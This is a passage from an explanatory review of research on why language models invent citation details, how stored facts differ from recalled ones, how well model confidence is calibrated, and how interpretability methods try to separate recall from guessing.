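*Where Fake Citations Are Made* covers 108,000 references generated by nine open models on 50 computer science topics. A program checked them against OpenAlex, a public database of publications, and a model with web search reviewed the doubtful cases. The author field had the most errors in every model. When asked to list fifteen papers at once, the models got 3% to 13% of author fields right, compared with 13% to 39% of venues (the journal or conference), 11% to 40% of titles and 22% to 41% of years. The best model got every field right in only 8% of its references.

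Qwen2.5 32B gave the correct DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, for 53.5% of references but the correct title for only 40.2%, which seems odd because a DOI is mostly an arbitrary string. The checking method may explain the gap. The program looked up a paper by its DOI when the reference included one, so a real DOI attached to the wrong title could count as a correct DOI and a wrong title.

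The researchers then searched Qwen2.5 32B for neurons whose activity predicted errors in a particular field of a reference, such as the title or authors. They selected between 30 and 224 of the model's roughly 1.8 million neurons for each field and changed their activity while the model wrote new references. Switching off the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy in every field.

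The evidence that each field has its own error neurons is weaker. Switching off the year neurons lowered year accuracy slightly, from 48.5% to 46.5%, while switching off the title neurons raised year accuracy to 54.5%. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so that six-point gain is about six more correct references. Making the title neurons four times as active had a much larger effect, cutting title accuracy to 4.7%, but it also ruined all the other fields, which suggests general disruption.

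In Qwen, probes trained on one field, such as the year, separated right details from wrong ones in that field with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92, but were close to chance on other fields. This suggests that Qwen has no single internal signal for guessing, because a probe that detected one in years should also have worked on authors. Probes transferred noticeably better between fields in a Mistral model, so the result may vary between models.

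### Why studies disagree about the weakest field

Rao and Callison-Burch found nearly the opposite ranking. Authors were among the most accurate fields, at 91.1%, and the least accurate were the issue number (72.0%), DOI (75.5%) and pages (77.5%). The studies used different tasks and scoring methods.

| | Niimi | *Where Fake Citations Are Made* | Rao and Callison-Burch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt supplies | A topic | A topic | The title and first author |
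| Web search | No | No | Yes |
| Author field is correct if | First author and co-authors scored separately | Rule not spelled out | The first author's surname matches |
| Pages scored | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weakest fields | Volume and pages, even for highly cited papers | Authors | Issue number, DOI and pages |

Rao and Callison-Burch's main test checked a surname that the prompt had supplied. When they required every author's surname to match, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, slightly below the accuracy for titles. A third of the entries that passed the main test but failed the stricter one left out co-authors.

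A full author list is also harder to get right because it has more parts. If a model got each name right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all eight names in a list right only 17% of the time. A year is a single item with perhaps ten plausible values, so a model can often guess it. Comparing raw accuracy between fields therefore doesn't show which details the model remembers best. That would also require knowing how often a model that had never seen the paper would get each field right.

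### An audit of ten models

Naser tested ten models, mostly the smaller ones in their makers' ranges, on topics from four fields. A program compared 69,557 references with three databases and gave each one a score:

$$s = 0.6\,T + 0.2\,A + 0.2\,Y$$

$T$, $A$ and $Y$ measure how well the title, authors and year match a real record, each on a scale from 0 to 100. If a reference needs a score of 80 to count as real, between 11.4% (GPT-5 mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of a model's references were classed as hallucinations. With a threshold of 65, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%. The lower threshold is probably better for judging whether a paper exists, because a model with web search confirmed 71 of 75 sampled references with scores between the two thresholds.

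Only 6% of the references that failed the stricter test resembled nothing in the databases. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references rather than invent new ones. That seems right, but the score can't show which details they distort. It leaves out the venue and pages, so a reference with an invented page range can still score 100. An exact title with the wrong authors and year scores 60, which puts it in a category Naser describes as corrupted versions of real titles.

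The overall rates may also overstate how well the models recall references. The models failed the stricter test 74.1% of the time when asked for recent papers and 55.0% of the time when asked for influential ones. The overall failure rate was lower, at 41.7%, probably because it includes prompts in which the models only had to choose papers from a supplied list.

Naser also ran each prompt three times. Of the references that a model gave in at least two runs, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. This fits the idea that recalled details are stable and guesses vary. But papers that a model chose from a supplied list would also be real and tend to recur, so including them would make these figures overstate how well repetition predicts that a reference is real.

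### Tracing errors to the training data

Researchers have also tried to find out where other kinds of wrong facts come from. For *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on nine tasks, including writing biographies and computer code. Between 4% and 86% of the facts GPT-4 gave were wrong, depending on the task.

They then sorted some of the errors into three types. In a type A error, the correct fact was in the training data but the model got it wrong. In a type B error, the training data contained the wrong fact, or a true one that the model took out of context. In a type C error, the training data contained neither, so the model made the fact up.

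Errors in code were often type B. Models sometimes import software packages that don't exist, and between 38% and 72% of the invented names, depending on the model, appeared in the text the researchers searched. Some were the names of local files in someone's project or of parts of other packages. Others, such as "my_class" and "yourapp", are placeholders that programmers often use. A model may produce a placeholder from a general pattern, so finding the name in the training data doesn't show that the model recalled it from a particular page.

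Errors about the education of US senators were often type A, because the correct college was in the searched text. But each question was whether any senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the right answer was always no. A model that answered yes then had to justify that answer, so the wrong college may well have come from the question.

This kind of tracing has serious limits. Of the models whose errors the researchers traced, only OLMo has public training data, so for Llama and GPT models they searched other large collections of web text. They relied mostly on exact matches and on names appearing in the same document, which can miss a fact in different words. A model's training data can also contain both the right and the wrong version of a fact, which makes the error type A and type B at once. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the text caused the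 error. (Ravichander and colleagues did test references, by asking for papers that support false claims, but they didn't trace the invented ones.)

### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

A type A error doesn't show whether the model failed to store the fact or stored it and failed to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues tried to separate the two for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each of 13 models the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually succeeded at either task. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four separate questions correctly without the passage. Two of those questions reversed the fact, for example by asking for the band instead of the club.

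The best models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning first let the models recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they otherwise could not. Models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but were often more than 25 percentage points worse at recalling the rare ones.

Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a model had to pass only one of two tests for storage but all four for knowledge. If it had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would meet the storage criterion 99% of the time and the knowledge criterion 66% of the time, a gap of 33 points even though the tests are equally hard. Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect must be smaller. The definitions also can't explain why models did as well on reverse questions as on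 direct ones in multiple-choice tests, but worse when they had to produce the answers themselves.

An invented detail therefore doesn't always mean that the model's memory of the right one is weak, since a different question might have retrieved it. But these facts come from Wikipedia, which many other websites copy. Models have probably stored far fewer page numbers of obscure papers.

### Inventions that become memories

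A model can also learn its own mistakes. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning and an answer and gets a reward if the answer is right. The reward reinforces everything the model wrote, including any false statements in the reasoning. In the six open models they trained, 25% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement.

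They turned each false statement $h$ into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one option, and tested saved versions of the model from before and after the training step that reinforced it:

$$m(h) = \text{average recall of } h \text{ afterwards} - \text{recall of } h \text{ just before}$$

On average, the models chose the falsehood 4.83 percentage points more often afterwards. For falsehoods they had generated about questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. It made almost no difference whether the model had retracted the statement later in its reasoning. When the right choice was "none of the above", the models became 7.23 points less likely to choose it.

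The effect is modest, and multiple-choice questions don't show how often a model would repeat the falsehood in an ordinary answer. But the probability the models assigned to the false statements also rose sharply, and the effect persisted through further training. Similarly, in Roediger and McDermott's word-list experiment, an earlier recall test made false "remember" judgements more common.

Recall and reconstruction are harder to tell apart when training reinforces a falsehood that the model produced. The model may be reconstructing the first time it states the falsehood. If it later repeats the falsehood because of that reinforcement, it is recalling something it learned in training, even though no document contained it. A method that correctly identified the later answer as recall would give the user no reason to doubt it.

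### Whether gist survives when details fail

In studies of references, most wrong references are at least on the right topic. This does not confirm that models keep the gist of a paper after losing its details, because the prompt supplied the topic in Niimi's study and in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, and the title itself in Rao and Callison-Burch's study.

A title is exact wording, so getting one right isn't evidence of gist. When GPT-4.1 gets a title and first author right but the pages wrong, it has retained some details but not others. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, models got titles right about as often as years, although a year is far easier to guess. This suggests that models store many titles word for word.

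None of these studies ran the fairer test of comparing recall of a paper's findings with recall of details that are equally hard to guess. Naser's scoring would also tend to miss cases where a model remembered only the gist of a title, because it compares titles by the words they share. A title with the right meaning in different words would score about as badly as an invented one.

### Whether wrong details drift towards the typical

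The closest evidence that wrong publication years drift toward the typical year is Naser's finding that references that failed verification had an average claimed age of 10.5 years, compared with 11.7 years for verified ones. But these are different sets of papers, and newer papers may simply be harder for models to recall. Showing drift requires comparing the wrong year with the right year for the same paper. None of these studies reports how far off the wrong years were or in which direction, so they don't test the prediction that errors should fall between the true year and the typical one. Naser has released the references, so researchers could test it on those that match a real paper.

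The evidence on names is just as limited. In one of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 correctly named Xuezhe Ma as the first author of a paper but gave the co-authors as Xu, Sun, He and Lin. The real paper has seven co-authors, including Zhou, Kong, Neubig and Zettlemoyer. The model replaced a varied list with common Chinese surnames like the first author's, as one would expect if it was filling in typical names. But this is one example, and none of these studies tested whether wrong names are usually more common than the right ones. Failed references in Naser's data also list slightly fewer authors (1.81 on average, compared with 2.07), but the shorter lists may just be incomplete.

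Wrong venues often resemble the right one. Rao and Callison-Burch report that models gave *Physical Review A* instead of *Physical Review Letters* and *JCO Oncology Practice* instead of the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. The second error replaces a leading journal with a more specialized one, so a tendency to give the best-known name wouldn't explain it. The faulty references Niimi reports have no consistent direction either. One assigns a NeurIPS conference paper to a journal, and another assigns a journal paper to NeurIPS.

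### Rival explanations

Differences in how often details appear in the training data could explain much of this, even if models use no schema. Web pages and articles often mention a paper's title and first author but rarely give the other authors, volume or pages outside a reference list. Frequency would explain why GPT-4.1 learns titles first, and perhaps why the models in Naser's audit did best on artificial intelligence and worst on structural engineering. It doesn't explain which wrong detail a model gives when it lacks the right one.

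Interference between similar papers could explain that. GPT-4.1 attributed a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. They wrote "Generative Adversarial Nets" in 2014 and "Generative Adversarial Networks" in 2020, while other researchers wrote surveys with similar titles. Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that settles into the stored pattern closest to its input. If two stored patterns are very similar, the network can settle into a blend of both. This is only an analogy, but the example looks more like a mixture of particular papers than a typical paper. (Researchers who look inside models similarly distinguish errors associated with stored knowledge of a subject from those that aren't.)

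Some errors may also come from pressure to answer, since the grading used in training rewards guesses. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 30B got 55% of titles right when asked for five papers and 34% when asked for fifteen. The first two papers in a list were the most accurate. The model may have run out of papers it knew and continued because the prompt required more. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. The two GPT-5 models gave about half as many references as most of the others and had the lowest error rates. Naser argues that asking for citations causes models to invent them, because no model cited anything in the control condition, but he had told models not to cite in that condition.

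Researchers could separate these explanations by training a model on invented papers, controlling how often each detail appears, how similar the papers are and which years and venues are typical. If frequency is what matters, a page range that appears as often as the title, and is as hard to guess, should be recalled about as well. If interference is responsible, wrong details should come from the most similar papers, even when those papers are unusual for the field. If the model relies on a schema, its errors should shift towards whichever year the researchers make typical, even for papers with no close neighbours. Letting the model leave fields blank without penalty would show how many errors come from pressure to answer.

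## What a model's confidence says about how it got an answer

A model needs a way to identify the uncertain fields of a reference before it can leave them blank, and the obvious measure is its confidence. Confidence might also show whether the model recalled a detail or guessed it. A recalled detail should have a high probability and come out the same every time, while a guess should vary. In Naser's audit, references that recurred across runs were more often real, which fits this pattern. If confidence tracked the origin of a detail closely enough, users wouldn't need the model to report whether it had recalled or guessed.

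### Three measures of confidence

Token probability comes straight from the model's output. Researchers multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, or average their logarithms so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. But a model that always gives the right capital of France may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the answer.

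Stated confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is, usually a number from 0 to 100. Anyone can ask for it, but the number is generated text and may not match what the model does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but wrote that it did not know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the model wrote that it did not know when asked directly, but made up a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

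The remaining measure is how often a model's answers have the same meaning when it is asked the same question several times. This works with any chatbot, though it takes several times as much computation as asking once.

### Knowing and being right

The claim that models largely know what they know goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to their answers matched how often those answers were right. This calibration got much worse when the last option was "none of the above".

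They then had a model answer a question and asked it whether that answer was true. Answers the model rated more than 50% likely to be true were correct far more often than its answers overall. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. The training target was the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. When trained only on trivia, the largest model made predictions with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on story completion.

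In this work, a model "knows" an answer if it answers correctly, by whatever method. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a good counterexample. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick numbers at random and be right about 75% of the time, so it would count as mostly knowing the answer. Confidence scores also rose when the researchers put a relevant document in the context. They should rise in that case, but this means a high score doesn't show whether the answer is in the weights or in the document.

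### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues are the main source of the claim that unstable answers mark confabulation. Their measure, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges. The entropy of the groups is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ has meaning $c$. If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can take its place.

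Suppose someone asks a model for a date ten times, and the answers fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Then

$$SE = -(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. The entropy of ten dates ranges from 2.30 nats when they all differ to 0 when they are all the same, whether that date is right or wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The tests included all wrong answers, even consistent errors that the measure isn't designed to catch, so 0.790 probably understates how well it detects inconsistent ones.

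Grouping by meaning can go wrong when answers differ only in how much detail they give. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes gave the correct full date, 1 October 1998. Because the year alone doesn't imply the full date, the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. A model that sometimes gives the gist and sometimes the details would therefore look uncertain even if it never contradicted itself.

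For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Sampling new answers avoids a problem that occurs in references, where a wrong volume number can get a high token probability because it matches a wrong year earlier in the reference.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

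Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested errors that a model repeats when it answers the same question again. They sampled 15 answers to each question that a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's most probable answer. The table gives the range of AUROC values for telling each kind of error from correct answers, across four models and two question sets.

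| | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows almost from the definition, since errors that never vary have an entropy of about zero. The other two rows are more informative. Neither measure depends on repeated sampling, and both still got much worse. (Probes trained on the models' internal activity did better, but they too lost accuracy.)

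Larger models made fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors, so checking whether samples agree may become less useful for detecting errors as models improve.

Some of these errors could be falsehoods that the models recalled from training text, like the one about the Great Wall. Different models train on much of the same text, so if most of the errors were recalled, the models should often share them. But Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. This suggests that many self-consistent errors come from something particular to the model, perhaps a reconstruction that produces the same answer each time. The evidence is weak, though, because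 the Llama model is five times as large and may have known more of the answers.

### Confabulation and semantic illusion

Kim and colleagues varied the question as well as the sampling. If some rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. If every attempt fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

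Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions without documents. With ten rephrasings of each question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and 2% included an expression of doubt in at least one attempt. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% of errors and errors with expressed doubt rose to 32%. This is encouraging because it suggests that the models could often tell that they lacked an answer but didn't say so unless invited. However, an error no longer counted as a confabulation if the model expressed doubt in even one attempt, so the change doesn't show that the models would usually have admitted ignorance.

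Errors in answers that stayed confident were the hardest to detect. Seven detection methods that rely on uncertainty missed an average of 50.4% of them, compared with 35.9% of semantic illusions, although results varied widely between methods. Without the invitation to express doubt, these methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations.

Kim and colleagues take a right answer under at least one rephrasing as a sign that the model has access to the fact, but some of these answers may be lucky guesses. If a question has ten equally plausible answers and a model guesses afresh each time, it will be right at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, and in thirty attempts about 96% of the time. For a typical semantic illusion, the models were right on only 13% to 17% of the 30 rephrasings, which could reflect either guessing among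 a few candidates or poor retrieval. The answers classed as confabulations are also a mixture, because a false belief recalled accurately from training text should survive rephrasing, as a stable invention does.

### How well calibrated recent models are

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

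In one of the sets, models had to guess how long a person lived, given only the person's sex and an age they had reached, and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables give the true chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated chance averaged 53.4%, and the true figure for its guesses was 53.8%. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. It averaged 0.037 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.150 for the other six. A model may recall statistics about lifespans, but it can't recall the age at death of a person described only by sex and an age they had reached. Good calibration is therefore possible when every answer is an estimate from general knowledge.

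ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875.

| | Share right | Brier score |
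|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 |
| One person with internet access and a minute per question | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was right less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro but had the same Brier score, so its confidence must have separated its right and wrong answers better. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than the guesser.

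A quarter of the questions test verbatim recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. Another quarter ask for things that a model can't have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, as someone guessing would, but they were right far more often than that. The Brier score penalizes this as underconfidence. Yet the 25% correctly indicated to the user that the model was guessing, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would have hidden this by stating a higher number.

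Calibration also depends on the kind of task. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after answering. Calibration was better on trivia than on logic problems, and it changed less from before answering to after. On logic problems, Claude's calibration error rose from 0.341 before answering to 0.472 after. Reasoning can apparently make a model more confident in an answer without improving the answer.

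### The effect of post-training

Much of what we know about calibration comes from base models, but chatbots go through further training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated but the model was much less so after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues found the same pattern in their own models and largely corrected it by raising the sampling temperature to 2.5.

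This suggests that reinforcement learning had sharpened the probabilities roughly as a low temperature would. If the same sharpening applied to the four dates in the example above, the leading date's share would rise from 40% to 59%, and semantic entropy would fall from 1.28 to 0.98 nats. The guess would look more like a memory even though the model had no new information about the date.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured how often a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. If 70% of a model's samples gave the same answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time. Models trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned before answering.

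Nakkiran and colleagues argue, as Kalai and colleagues do, that training removes any miscalibration that a simple adjustment could fix, such as a base model being right only 60% of the time when 70% of its samples agree. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is hard when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. Nakkiran and colleagues proved only part of this argument, though their experiments fit it.

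Reasoning models did well in the study by Michael and colleagues, which may seem to contradict this. However, that study measured the numbers that models stated, not how often their samples agreed. A model could reach the same wrong answer every time and still state a sensible 60%. (Developers can also reward calibrated statements during training, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does.)

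### Confidence and the four kinds of answer

Suppose a user trusts every answer that stays the same when they ask again. The table shows how this rule works for the four kinds of answer, with wrong reconstructions split by whether they vary.

| Kind of answer | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled and right | The text of *Harry Potter* | The user trusts it |
| Recalled and wrong | The Great Wall seen from the Moon | The user trusts a falsehood |
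| Reconstructed and right | "Sweden" as Lindgren's birthplace | The user trusts it, with no sign that it was a guess |
| Reconstructed and wrong, varying | Three dates for Kalai's birthday | The user rejects it |
| Reconstructed and wrong, stable | "Sweden" for an author with a Swedish name who was born in Finland | The user trusts a falsehood |

The rule catches only the varying guesses. It can also reject a real but weak memory.

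Entropy can be a poor measure of memory, because a pure guess can look more certain than an answer based partly on memory. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the entropy is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$. In the earlier example, combining a blurry trace of a paper's year with knowledge of its field left a variance of 8, which gives 2.46 nats. If the model has no trace of a paper but knows it came from a workshop series whose papers nearly all appeared within a year or two of each other ($\sigma = 1$), the entropy is only 1.42 nats, because the workshop's dates are easier to guess.

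### Whether confidence is enough

Most users may not need to know whether a model recalled an answer or reconstructed it. Someone who asks for a reference wants to know which details to check. If the model attached "98%" to the first author and "40%" to the page range, and those numbers were accurate, they would know to check the page range.

Suppose that checking a detail costs $c$, that an undetected error costs $L$, and that the detail is right with probability $p$. Checking is worthwhile if

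$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

If a check takes two minutes and an error would waste half an hour, the user should check any answer with less than about a 93% chance of being correct. Whether the model recalled or reconstructed the detail matters to this decision only through its effect on $p$. A source label without a probability could mislead users by encouraging them to trust the recalled but false claim about the Great Wall and doubt the reconstructed but correct "Sweden".

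A model's confidence is also easier to test than its report of how it got an answer, because the test requires only an answer key. The confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed does not depend on a theory of memory.

This is a strong argument, but it assumes that $p$ is accurate for the detail in question. Calibration is an average over many questions, so a model can be well calibrated overall but badly overconfident about the page numbers of obscure papers. A user who asks about one of these papers has no way of noticing the overconfidence.

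### When the source matters

Quoting an author means claiming that they wrote those exact words, so a quotation can express the author's view accurately and still be wrong. The user needs to know whether the wording is exact, and a model's high confidence that the content is true doesn't establish that.

The same is true when someone asks what a document says. If a lawyer pastes in a contract and asks for the notice period, "30 days" may be a good guess because most such contracts have it, but the lawyer wants the figure in this one. The model could instead state its confidence that this contract says 30 days. That would work if the model kept this claim separate from the claim that 30 days is typical, but asking it to do so is close to asking it to report its source.

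Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on questions about invented financial documents. Adding irrelevant files to the relevant ones lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 from 89.4% to 77.9%, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85.2% to 67.5%. Sánchez argues that confidence is no substitute for evidence when a person has to sign for the result, and that each claim should come with a "receipt", a link to the file that supports it. The person can check a receipt without trusting the model, but it doesn't show how the model reached the answer, because the model could have guessed a figure first and found a matching file later. A model that answers from its weights has no file to link to unless it searches for one.

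Knowing the source would also help users decide how to check an answer, since a model could report the same 90% confidence whether it guessed, misread a document, or recalled a popular falsehood. If it guessed, asking again may be enough to expose the guess. If it misread a document, the user should open the document. If it recalled a falsehood, asking again will produce the same answer, and a web search may turn up the pages it learned the falsehood from, so the user needs a source that doesn't depend on those pages.

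## Looking inside the model for signs of recall or guessing

A model may compute a recalled fact and a guess differently even when it is equally confident in both. Researchers who have the model's weights can record this computation as the model answers. If recall and reconstruction differ in these recordings, a probe could tell them apart.

Each layer of a language model updates every token's internal state, a long list of numbers, using two kinds of component, attention and feed-forward blocks. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and attention weights measure how much each token draws on each earlier one. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Many researchers think the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store much of a model's information about people and places.

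### Attention patterns in memorized text

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, studied three Pythia models using 64-token passages, some of them extractable and some not. In each layer, the attention weights for a passage form a 64-by-64 grid, where a repeated phrase shows up as a diagonal line. The researchers therefore trained convolutional neural networks, which are best known for recognizing images, to sort passages by these grids alone.

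A classifier should be less accurate on a category that combines passages the model handles in different ways. Dentan and colleagues compared 54 ways of dividing the passages and judged each by the F1 score of its worst category. The older division into recited, reconstructed and recollected text, plus non-memorized text, scored 64.7%. The best division, into three categories they call non-memorized, guess and recall, scored 89.0%.

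Choosing among three options is easier than choosing among four, so these scores aren't directly comparable. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, they are about 84% and 53%, which is still a clear difference. In the older division, the classifiers did worst on recollected text, the passages that models seemed to memorize from only a few copies. They often confused it with the other two kinds of memorized text, which supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion that models rarely memorize a passage from so little exposure. The two best divisions didn't use the number of copies.

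The researchers then traced which parts of the grids the classifiers relied on. For guessed passages in the largest model, the lower layers mattered most, with a peak at layer 6 of 36, and the useful attention weights linked the continuation to similar stretches of the opening. For recalled passages, the top layers mattered most, peaking at the last one, where each token attended to the few tokens just before it. For non-memorized text, the middle layers mattered more.

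The pattern for recall is odd if one thinks of recall as lookup. Dentan and colleagues explain it with the earlier finding that a model stores only some tokens of a memorized passage and fills in the others from nearby words. If they are right, the classifier detects recall partly by detecting this filling in.

The study's "guess" also differs from gist reconstruction. A passage is classed as a guess if its continuation repeats, counts upward, or shares about half its wording with the opening. In such cases the model can copy much of the answer from its context. Every guessed or recalled passage exactly matches the training data, so the classifiers were given no examples of invented details. The result is good evidence that attention differs between copying a pattern and producing stored text, but an invented detail, such as a made-up page range, fits neither category.

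### Four ways to complete a fact

Saynova and colleagues studied single facts, which are closer to the problem of invented details. They argue that earlier research on how models recall facts treated every correct answer as recall. In a widely used set of 1,209 correct answers from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, they found 510 that probably relied on a shortcut such as the sound of a name. In another check, they found 365 answers about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized them.

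PRISM sorts a model's completions into generic text, guesswork, heuristics and exact recall. Each model needs a separate set of examples because models store different facts. A completion counts as a fact only if it is the right type of thing, such as a place after "was born in". It counts as confident if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the prompt, and as guesswork if it appears for only one.

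The researchers then divided the confident answers by checking whether the answer overlapped with the subject's name, whether the name suggested a nationality, and whether the wording favoured one answer regardless of the person. For the heuristics set, they used invented people because the model can't have stored anything about them, and kept confident answers that one of these cues could explain. For exact recall, they used real, well-known subjects and kept confident, correct answers without any of these cues.

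The study's motivating example, answering "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren, would probably end up in neither set. It doesn't qualify as exact recall because the answer can be guessed from her name, and it doesn't belong in the heuristics set because she is a real person. Excluding ambiguous cases like this makes both sets cleaner, but these are the cases where a probe would be most useful.

Saynova and colleagues compared the sets by causal tracing, a method from 2022. The experimenter runs the model normally and then again with noise added to the subject's name, so that the original answer becomes less likely. In further noisy runs, the experimenter restores the original internal state at one token and one layer at a time, and measures how much of the lost probability comes back:

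$$\text{share restored} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}$$

A share near 1 means this one state is enough to bring the answer back. In another test, the researchers stopped the prompt's last token from attending to the subject and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL.

| | Where restoring a state helps most | Largest fall when the subject is blocked |
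|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name | 80% |
| Heuristics | No single place | Little or none |
| Guesswork | Late layers, at the last token of the prompt | 40% |
| Generic text | Late layers, at the last token of the prompt | 7% |

When a model recalls a fact about Tokyo, the middle layers seem to retrieve it while processing the word "Tokyo", and attention carries it to the end of the prompt. When the model guesses, the late layers produce an answer of the right type, relying more on the rest of the sentence. Causal tracing gave similar results in the two Llama 2 models.

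Pooling the sets hid these differences. A sample with about a third each of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork showed the same peak in the middle layers as exact recall alone. Someone who saw only the average would have concluded that the model recalled every answer, although about two thirds came from heuristics or guesswork.

The researchers also trained a small neural network to identify the type of a single completion from its causal tracing results. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 25%. This is the most direct attempt here to identify the origin of an answer from a model's internals, but the network may have learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, because all the heuristics items are about invented people and all the exact recall items are about famous ones. It may also be partly detecting confidence, since Saynova and colleagues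 report that their results change with the probability of the prediction.

### Errors that draw on the subject

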